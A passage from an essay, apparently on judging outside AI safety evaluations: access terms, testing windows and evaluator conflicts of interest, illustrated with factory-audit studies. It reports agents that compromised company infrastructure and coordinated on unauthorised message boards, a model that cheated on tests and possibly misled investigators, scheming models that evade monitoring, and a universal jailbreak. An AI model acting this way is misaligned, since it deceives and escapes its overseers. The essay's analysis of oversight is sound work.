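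The records include "select" alignment evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and documentation of safety cases, the company's structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If OpenAI selected the evaluations, it could have chosen its best ones, and a favourable review would then be weak evidence about the others. Transluce can reduce this problem by using some of its own tools and evaluations on the models. If these find deception that OpenAI's tests missed, Transluce will have direct evidence of a gap.

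Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The published terms don't require OpenAI to have a specific reason for refusing, so they are weaker than the standard Charnock and colleagues propose. But Transluce promises to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI may have to explain refusals that would otherwise have stayed private. However, an evaluator that wants a smooth relationship may avoid asking for things it expects the company to refuse, which would keep the list of refusals short. Readers of the final report should therefore look for obvious requests that Transluce never made, as well as those that OpenAI declined.

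OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Such vetting is common, and even international nuclear safeguards require a country's consent to individual inspectors. It becomes suspicious if a company uses it to keep out its most knowledgeable critics. Transluce promises to report refusals of access, but the announcement doesn't extend that promise to people OpenAI rejects. It would be easy to also report how many people were rejected and the general grounds.

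If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can raise the matter with OpenAI's executives and then with the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. It can also go directly to the committee. This allows a refused request to be reconsidered, though the announcement doesn't say that the committee must overrule a refusal.

The published list of access doesn't include interviews, model internals or live monitoring systems, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but, like other critics, found that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The pilot falls between the first two levels described by Brundage and colleagues, with the short duration of the first and some of the documents of the second. It could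 support a statement such as "OpenAI's tests missed these kinds of deception in these released models", but not "OpenAI's models are aligned" or "OpenAI would notice if an internal agent misbehaved". Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, and whether it has fewer gaps will be better evidence about OpenAI's intentions than the pilot alone.

### What METR could not examine after the Hugging Face attack

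The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was narrower than the phrase "independent investigation" suggests. OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable but also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

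The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. According to a later OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

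Within that scope, the investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the model under changed conditions to test their explanations. They also couldn't access data from OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request datasets, though OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

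The first set of about 285 transcripts shows why it matters who selects the records. OpenAI assembled it by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had helped in other ways. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set. To test how complete the collection was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

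That check gives readers good reason to trust METR's account of what the agents did during those weeks. An official or a customer would probably ask first whether it could happen again. The investigation offers very little help with that question, because the agreed scope excluded the safeguards and the repairs.

### Factories that passed their audits

Clothing brands have relied on outside inspections of their suppliers for decades. Two disasters show what a reader can miss by looking only at the certificate without checking what the inspection covered.

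On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, after a local subcontractor inspected it. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many workers. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the locked exits would have trapped workers in an accidental fire too.

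SA8000 covers health and safety, so the inspectors were entitled to look at the exits, but their actual examination was too weak to justify the certificate. An inspector sees a factory only on the day of the visit, and a manager can unlock the doors that morning. Similarly, a list of everything an AI evaluator "may" examine doesn't show how thorough the evaluation was. The reader needs to know what the evaluator did examine and whether the company could have prepared that material for the evaluation.

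Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Inspectors had audited at least two of the factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an association of retailers and importers. The initiative later said the audits covered working conditions and did not cover the building's structure. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission, and large cracks had appeared in the walls the day before the collapse. An inspector could have completed the audit form correctly without learning about the added floors or the cracks.

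At OpenAI, the agents communicated through a server that supplied them with software packages and did not keep its users' activity separate. An evaluator who sent questions to the model through an API, however skilfully, would never have found that server. Before relying on a favourable report, a reader should therefore list the ways serious harm could happen and mark those outside the evaluator's scope, especially any that the company's publicity implies were checked.

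### Testing a company's reasons for refusing

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, published by an agency of the US Commerce Department in 2024, lists three risks: loss of trade secrets, damage to the controls that prevent misuse, and harm to the privacy of people whose data an evaluator might see. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards. A court could also force a company to disclose an outsider's findings. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach.

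A company's reason for withholding something is more convincing if it is specific to the evaluator and the item. Security might justify keeping weights off an outsider's laptop, but not refusing to let the same person work with them on a company machine in a locked room. In American patent cases, a rival's representatives may inspect a company's source code on secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies taken away. Companies planning a merger share competitive secrets in similar "clean rooms". If businesses can do this with their competitors, trade secrets alone can't justify refusing a nonprofit evaluator all access.

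A reader can also compare the evaluator's access with that of the company's own staff. Charnock and colleagues observe that employees may be free to move directly to a competitor, whereas an evaluator's contract can impose a waiting period. If the terms are strict enough, the evaluator may pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee does. OpenAI refused to let METR query the model from the Hugging Face incident, but it gave a specific reason and said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. The refusal is therefore little evidence of bad faith, though it left an important question unanswered.

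Protecting customer data is a strong reason to withhold private conversations, but a weak reason to withhold records of internal tests, which usually contain no customer data. When test records do include customer data, the company can still remove names or provide a sample.

Technical methods may make some refusals of access harder to defend. Apollo Research suggests tools that would let evaluators analyze a model's internals without being able to copy them. Evaluators need secrecy too, because a company that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that arrangements for outside testing must protect both sides. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial along these lines. It uses cryptographically secure environments, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum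 (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Such methods suit tests of a model's abilities, but they help much less with a question like "who decided to ignore this alert?", which the evaluator needs a conversation or a meeting record to answer.

The pattern of a company's refusals can be more informative than any single refusal. A company that readily shares valuable technical material but withholds incident logs and records of launch decisions is probably protecting its reputation more than its secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that scrutiny creates reputational and legal risks for companies, but argue that companies will largely have to accept these risks because scrutiny is partly meant to find improprieties.

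### Access that produces little evidence

METR's investigation also illustrates the Brookings point that access is not evidence. The investigators had six days on site and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

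METR disclosed all this, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. A company announcement that evaluators "had access to over a thousand transcripts" would have sounded more impressive but been less informative. The useful details are how many records people read themselves, how they chose them, which attacks they tried on which systems, and what they would have expected to see if something were wrong.

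## Checking whether testing came early enough to matter

An evaluator with good access can still have no effect on a release if the access comes too late. After the evaluator reports a serious fault, someone has to confirm it, fix it and test the fixed model. If the company launches before this work is finished, the public gets a model that still has the fault, though the finding may improve the next one.

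The *testing window* is the time between a partner's first access to a model and the company's release decision. Companies rarely publish the date of that decision, so outsiders usually have to count to the launch date, which makes the window look longer than it was.

### A ten-day window

Suppose a company gives an evaluator access to a model ten working days before launch. The evaluator spends three days connecting its tools to the model and checking that its tests run properly, four days testing, and one day analysing the results. At the end of day 8, two working days before launch, it reports that users can get past the filter on weapons questions. If the repair takes five days, the company will finish it on day 13, so the finding can affect the release only if the company delays the launch by at least three days.

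That schedule leaves out confirmation and retesting. If the company's engineers need a day to reproduce the fault and the evaluator needs two days to attack the repaired filter, the work after the report takes eight days. To keep the launch date, the evaluator would have to report by the end of day 2, while it is still setting up. With a window of 20 working days, it could report as late as day 12. Setup and analysis would leave eight of those days for testing, twice as many as before.

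A company can leave out a risky feature or restrict the model to vetted customers almost at once, but retraining the model could take much longer than five days. An evaluator can also report a fault on the day it appears instead of waiting for the full analysis.

Analysis can also be hard to rush. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

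A day of access may also allow less than a full day of testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If a set of tests needs four days at full speed and the shared connection runs at half speed, the evaluator in the example will finish only half of them.

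### Documented windows

Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model, down from weeks. Published figures are patchy, but they show that short windows are common. The table lists the newest models first. All the figures except the one for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so anyone relying on a figure should check it in the original document.

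| Model | Release | Partner | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | None in METR's summary |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
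| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
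| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" |

The European Union's code of practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. Among the entries with a definite length, GPT-5 comes closest to that standard. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release and worked on the evaluation for three of those weeks. A minor update to a familiar model may need less time, but several of the shortest windows were for flagship models.

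A few entries also show how long the company had between testing and release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch. The UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release, and METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. If OpenAI had then spent five days on a repair, METR would have had only about a day to test it. Companies may have had more time than these gaps suggest, since evaluators can report a serious finding while they are still testing.

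Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an outside tester having too little time to answer the question. Apollo Research received one checkpoint 12 days before the launch and another two days later, and has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card. The partnership looks better than it would if Apollo had given a hurried verdict or Anthropic had merely listed Apollo among the testers. But Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

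The table isn't suitable for ranking companies. OpenAI and Anthropic fill most of it because they and their evaluators disclosed some figures, while a company that publishes nothing about its testing windows doesn't appear in it. Readers shouldn't assume that an undisclosed testing window was long enough.

### Two disputes from 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the cut affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays that testers had six months with GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

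OpenAI responded that it still put safety first and pointed to automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter tests, because software can now do in hours what took people weeks, but it does much less to shorten the time needed to fix the problems that tests find.

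The testing periods in the table partly support the newspaper's account. METR spent six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, but it had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released the same month as the report, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long each expert had the model. Many individual experts trying out a model over several months are doing different work from one organisation running a fixed set of tests, so a fall from months to days doesn't show that the same work got less time.

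The second dispute was about when a partner first got access. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute was among the model's outside testers, but press reports said that the institute had received the model only after the March release. If so, its findings could have influenced later versions but not Google's decision to release the first one. A company can truthfully say that an institute tested its model without saying whether the tests came early enough to inform the decision to release it.

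### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

A longer testing window before launch would not help with harm that happens earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model with aims its developers didn't intend could do serious damage while the company uses it internally, for instance by running copies of itself without permission or by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that many risks lie in the company's procedures and that a model may recognise a test, though these points concern access more than timing.

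Apollo Research's earlier essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why testing during training might reveal more. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A half-trained model may have the unwanted aims but fail to meet one of these conditions, and by the final checkpoint it may meet both.

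An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint also can't tell how the company responded to earlier problems. Suppose a model begins to write alarming things in its reasoning, and the developers add training examples with nicer reasoning. One such correction may be sensible, but many may train the model to look harmless, and the evaluator can't tell how many there were. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they observed during training and how they reacted, and to let outsiders review the record.

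Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but it says it is very uncertain about this and concedes that some scheming might be undetectable throughout. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from demand for them. But METR, whose own test of GPT-5.6 Sol used the final checkpoint, similarly wrote that traditional pre-deployment testing can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring.

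OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The first people exposed to the faulty model were therefore OpenAI's own staff, as Apollo's argument predicts. But running the same tests earlier would not have caught the failures, so testing sooner is not enough if the tests can't detect the problem.

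OpenAI has since started running some of its own checks earlier. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff get access. An outside evaluator whose results counted towards the decision to allow internal use could prevent harm that a test at launch would come too late to stop.

### Early checkpoints and continuous access

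One objection to early testing is that the evaluator examines a model nobody will use. Further training might remove the fault the evaluator found or introduce a worse one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that someone must reassess a finding whenever the company deploys an update. Even late in development, the tested model may differ from the released one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, says that outsiders who want to repeat a company's tests may need a nearly identical version of the model, which is often difficult to provide.

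The objection justifies repeating the important tests on the final version, but not waiting until then to start testing. Early tests give the company time to repair a fault, and a short final round can check that the repair still works. The Forum itself says that outsiders reviewing a company's own methods are most useful early, while the company can still change the design. For example, the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments lasted several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations.

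Continuous access may matter more than a long testing window just before launch, because a company can change a model's tools or safeguards the week after. The UK's AISI describes a middle course in which testers return whenever the risk may have risen, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing ones, or when the company gives a released model new tools such as web search. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a plan closer to continuous access, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training, testing and internal use.

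Continuous access should also delay releases less. Apollo points out that tests on a final checkpoint hold up the release for as long as they last, whereas outsiders can study a training run while it continues. A company that refuses lengthy testing of the final checkpoint because of the delay therefore has less reason to refuse access during training.

But findings from continuous access can be easier to ignore than a bad result just before a launch, when the company has to make a decision. An evaluator who reports a worrying trend in the middle of training may get only a polite reply, because no decision is due. Apollo suggests keeping the first training-run assessments separate from release schedules, since their main value at this stage is in developing the methods. That is sensible for research, but such an assessment can't be expected to stop a particular model. Continuous access will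 have more influence if the contract names the decisions it is meant to inform, such as the start of internal use, and requires the company to consider the evaluator's findings before each one.

### What to look for

The testing period starts when the evaluator first has working access to the model, which may be weeks after the contract or the announcement. A reader can count the working days from then to launch, and find out how many were spent on setup and whether usage limits slowed the tests. If the company has published only "extensive external testing", the reader can ask the evaluator, who may be free to give the dates.

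The next check is whether the tested version was the one released. According to METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards. A description such as "near-final" or "an early snapshot" is less informative, and the company should be able to say what it changed after the test. If it added a filter, findings about the model's underlying abilities may still hold, but the safeguards would need to be tested again.

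If an evaluator finds a fault, it should also test the repair. The UK institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaign of outside testing had confirmed the final safeguards. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The finding came early enough for OpenAI to respond, which counts in the partnership's favour, and it shows that even a brief test can reveal a serious fault. However, the institute showed only that the earlier safeguards failed, so readers have to trust OpenAI and testers working for it about the safeguards that customers received.

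Finally, it matters whether the company had already announced the launch date when testing began. If it had, a serious finding would have forced it to choose between launching with an unrepaired fault and delaying publicly. Postponing an announced launch because of an evaluator's report is much stronger evidence of a genuine partnership than changing a date nobody knew. Even a private date may have been almost as hard to move because of promises to customers or investors. An employee or official with access to the launch plan can ask whether it allowed time for repairs, and whether anyone had written down, before the tests began, which results would postpone the release.

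## Checking who chooses, pays and can drop the partner

An evaluator with good access and plenty of time may still soften its report if the company can replace it with a more lenient evaluator. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from studies of factory audits, including an experiment that changed who hired the auditors and measured the effect on their reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

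In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

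*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that the audits worked badly. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that they were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, though auditing a typical textile plant properly cost around 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the readings.

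The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and put them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
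- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges re-measured a sample of the plants that had kept the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without its reading seeming suspiciously low, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

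Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Anyone who trusts an AI evaluator because its staff have good reputations should still look at the terms those staff work under.

About six months after the last audit visits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This result is less certain than the one about false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers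 had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks their work. And an auditor assigned at random may skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

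### Nearly 17,000 supplier audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought from the factories. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

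Training had a larger effect. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. All-male teams recorded around 6% fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference.

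The study compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain its results. But nobody re-inspected the factories, so the data can't prove that auditors who recorded fewer violations had missed or hidden some.

An 8% gap is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, possibly because the brands usually controlled the audits and decided who paid, so a factory that paid often couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. The two studies measured different things in different places, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays. This is important for AI because several well-known evaluators refuse fees but can work only with companies that invite them.

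### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system looks a lot like the arrangements governments are now introducing for AI. Companies will hire their own auditors under both the Illinois law, whose audits start in 2028, and the White House accord. Plants in Gujarat also had to hire qualified outside auditors, who falsely reported almost a third of readings as compliant. A legal requirement and a licensed auditor therefore don't alone make an audit trustworthy.

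Re-checking is harder in AI than in pollution. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team should get roughly the same reading. Two competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree, for instance about whether a model that cheats has failed the task. If evaluators earned more for matching a second team, they might use the most conventional tests. The second team would also need the same access to the same version of the model.

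Random assignment would also achieve less in AI. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but a leading AI company might find only a handful of evaluators able to test for a given risk, and it could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

The regulator in Gujarat could also penalize a plant after an unfavorable report. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest audits reduced pollution because plants expected consequences, but an equally honest report on an AI model may have no consequences for the company.

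Finally, the Gujarat auditors were commercial firms competing on price, whereas many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI. These evaluators are unlikely to invent results. They are more likely to drop an awkward question or soften a sentence, and re-measuring would not reveal that.

### Money, shares and the next invitation

Kalkar and colleagues point out that the company controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or only invites them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The same fee might be a third of a small evaluator's income and a negligible share of Accenture's. But a large consultancy may sell a company many other services, so a reader should ask about all the business between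 them, not only the evaluation contract.

Credit ratings show why the total business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

A company that gives an evaluator free computing credits is paying it in kind. Testing a large model for weeks is expensive, and the company can withdraw credits the evaluator relies on as easily as it can withdraw a fee. The report should state the amount of credits, along with any grants.

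An investor's stake can bias an evaluator in either direction. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, it might gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, so readers should be more careful with a harsh report from Goodfire than with a kind one. Goodfire also faces pressure to be lenient, because as a commercial firm it may want more work from OpenAI, and because a finding that made every leading model look dangerous would hurt Anthropic too.

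Donors have a less direct influence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of the funder's money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A damaging report could in theory lower share prices and shrink a future grant. But that would take more steps than a company cancelling a contract, and a grant already made doesn't depend on any one report's conclusions.

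In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the donors a bigger problem than that. He mapped the links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI safety. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He made the map with extensive help from AI and invited corrections, so individual links are worth checking before relying on them.

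The oil comparison leaves out why these donors give. Many fund evaluators because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, which would bias an evaluator more towards alarm than flattery. Donors may have the most influence over which risks an evaluator studies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, and Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture as well as capture by industry. When several evaluators share a donor, their agreement about what matters is also weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

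Evaluators depend on companies to invite them back, and this dependence is the hardest to remove because it affects even evaluators that take no money from companies. METR says it takes no money from the leading companies, but it admitted that wanting to keep good relations with companies had affected some judgment calls in its Hugging Face report.

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of inviting an evaluator back after each mild report and a 60% chance after each harsh one. An evaluator that always writes mild reports would get an average of nine further invitations, compared with 1.5 for one that always writes harsh reports. The evaluator can notice this difference even if the company never threatens anyone. An evaluator that works with several companies can keep working if it loses one of them, unless the others also start to avoid it.

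### The evaluators' own rules

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the main set of rules that evaluators have written for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist, and states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Young professions normally write their own rules, but an evaluator that reports meeting AEF-1 is grading itself against a standard written by its own field.

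Bak-Coleman quotes a condition for independence that the company "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares in the evaluator held by the company's competitors. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

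The forum set out broader demands in an open letter on 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The leading AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
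2. Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to reach the company's board directly.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to sensitive customer data.

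The ban on ownership covers all the leading AI companies, while AEF-1's condition covers only the company under evaluation. A minority stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably still be allowed. Large consultancies could find it hard to comply with the ban on other significant business.

The letter permits ordinary fees and doesn't specify who should choose the evaluator. The fourth condition comes closest to covering repeat invitations, but it's unclear whether quietly not inviting an evaluator back counts as retaliation. A company could meet nearly all five conditions and still replace its toughest evaluator every year.

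### Where the rules leave gaps

After Bak-Coleman published his map, people involved with the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied in December with a list of its loopholes. Its employment item, for example, covers only people who *simultaneously* work for the company or a rival. It misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer from the company. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too. *PNAS*, a leading American journal, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

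Bak-Coleman gives three examples. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that report's checklist doesn't mention his recent employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

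None of these examples shows that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the job talks, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the checklist didn't require. This counts in METR's favour and also shows that the checklist is too narrow. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may well cover a job offer, but someone who reads only the checklist would see a truthful "No" and conclude there was nothing to worry about.

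He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company she still works for. In the subtler case of the Hugging Face investigator married to Paul Christiano, METR's reply relied on the date Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but a reader would also need to know when discussions about the seat began.

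Bak-Coleman's last two objections are that AEF-1 can't deal with the conflict of interest created by wanting future access, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adding a question about donors' stakes to the checklist would be a fairly easy fix for the latter. No disclosure form can fix the conflict over access, because every evaluator that hopes to work with a company again has it.

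METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is the closest the evaluators come to a general answer. Under it, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than a checklist because it covers shares, friendships and job offers. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and publishing the details would let outsiders decide for themselves.

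### Why some overlap is unavoidable

The evaluators' defenders argue, with good reason, that evaluators benefit from having worked for AI companies. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and some of what an evaluator needs to know is hard to learn anywhere else. For example, someone who has built a monitoring system for AI agents knows where such systems tend to fail. If the field excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years, it would lose many of its best people, and its reports might be independent but shallow.

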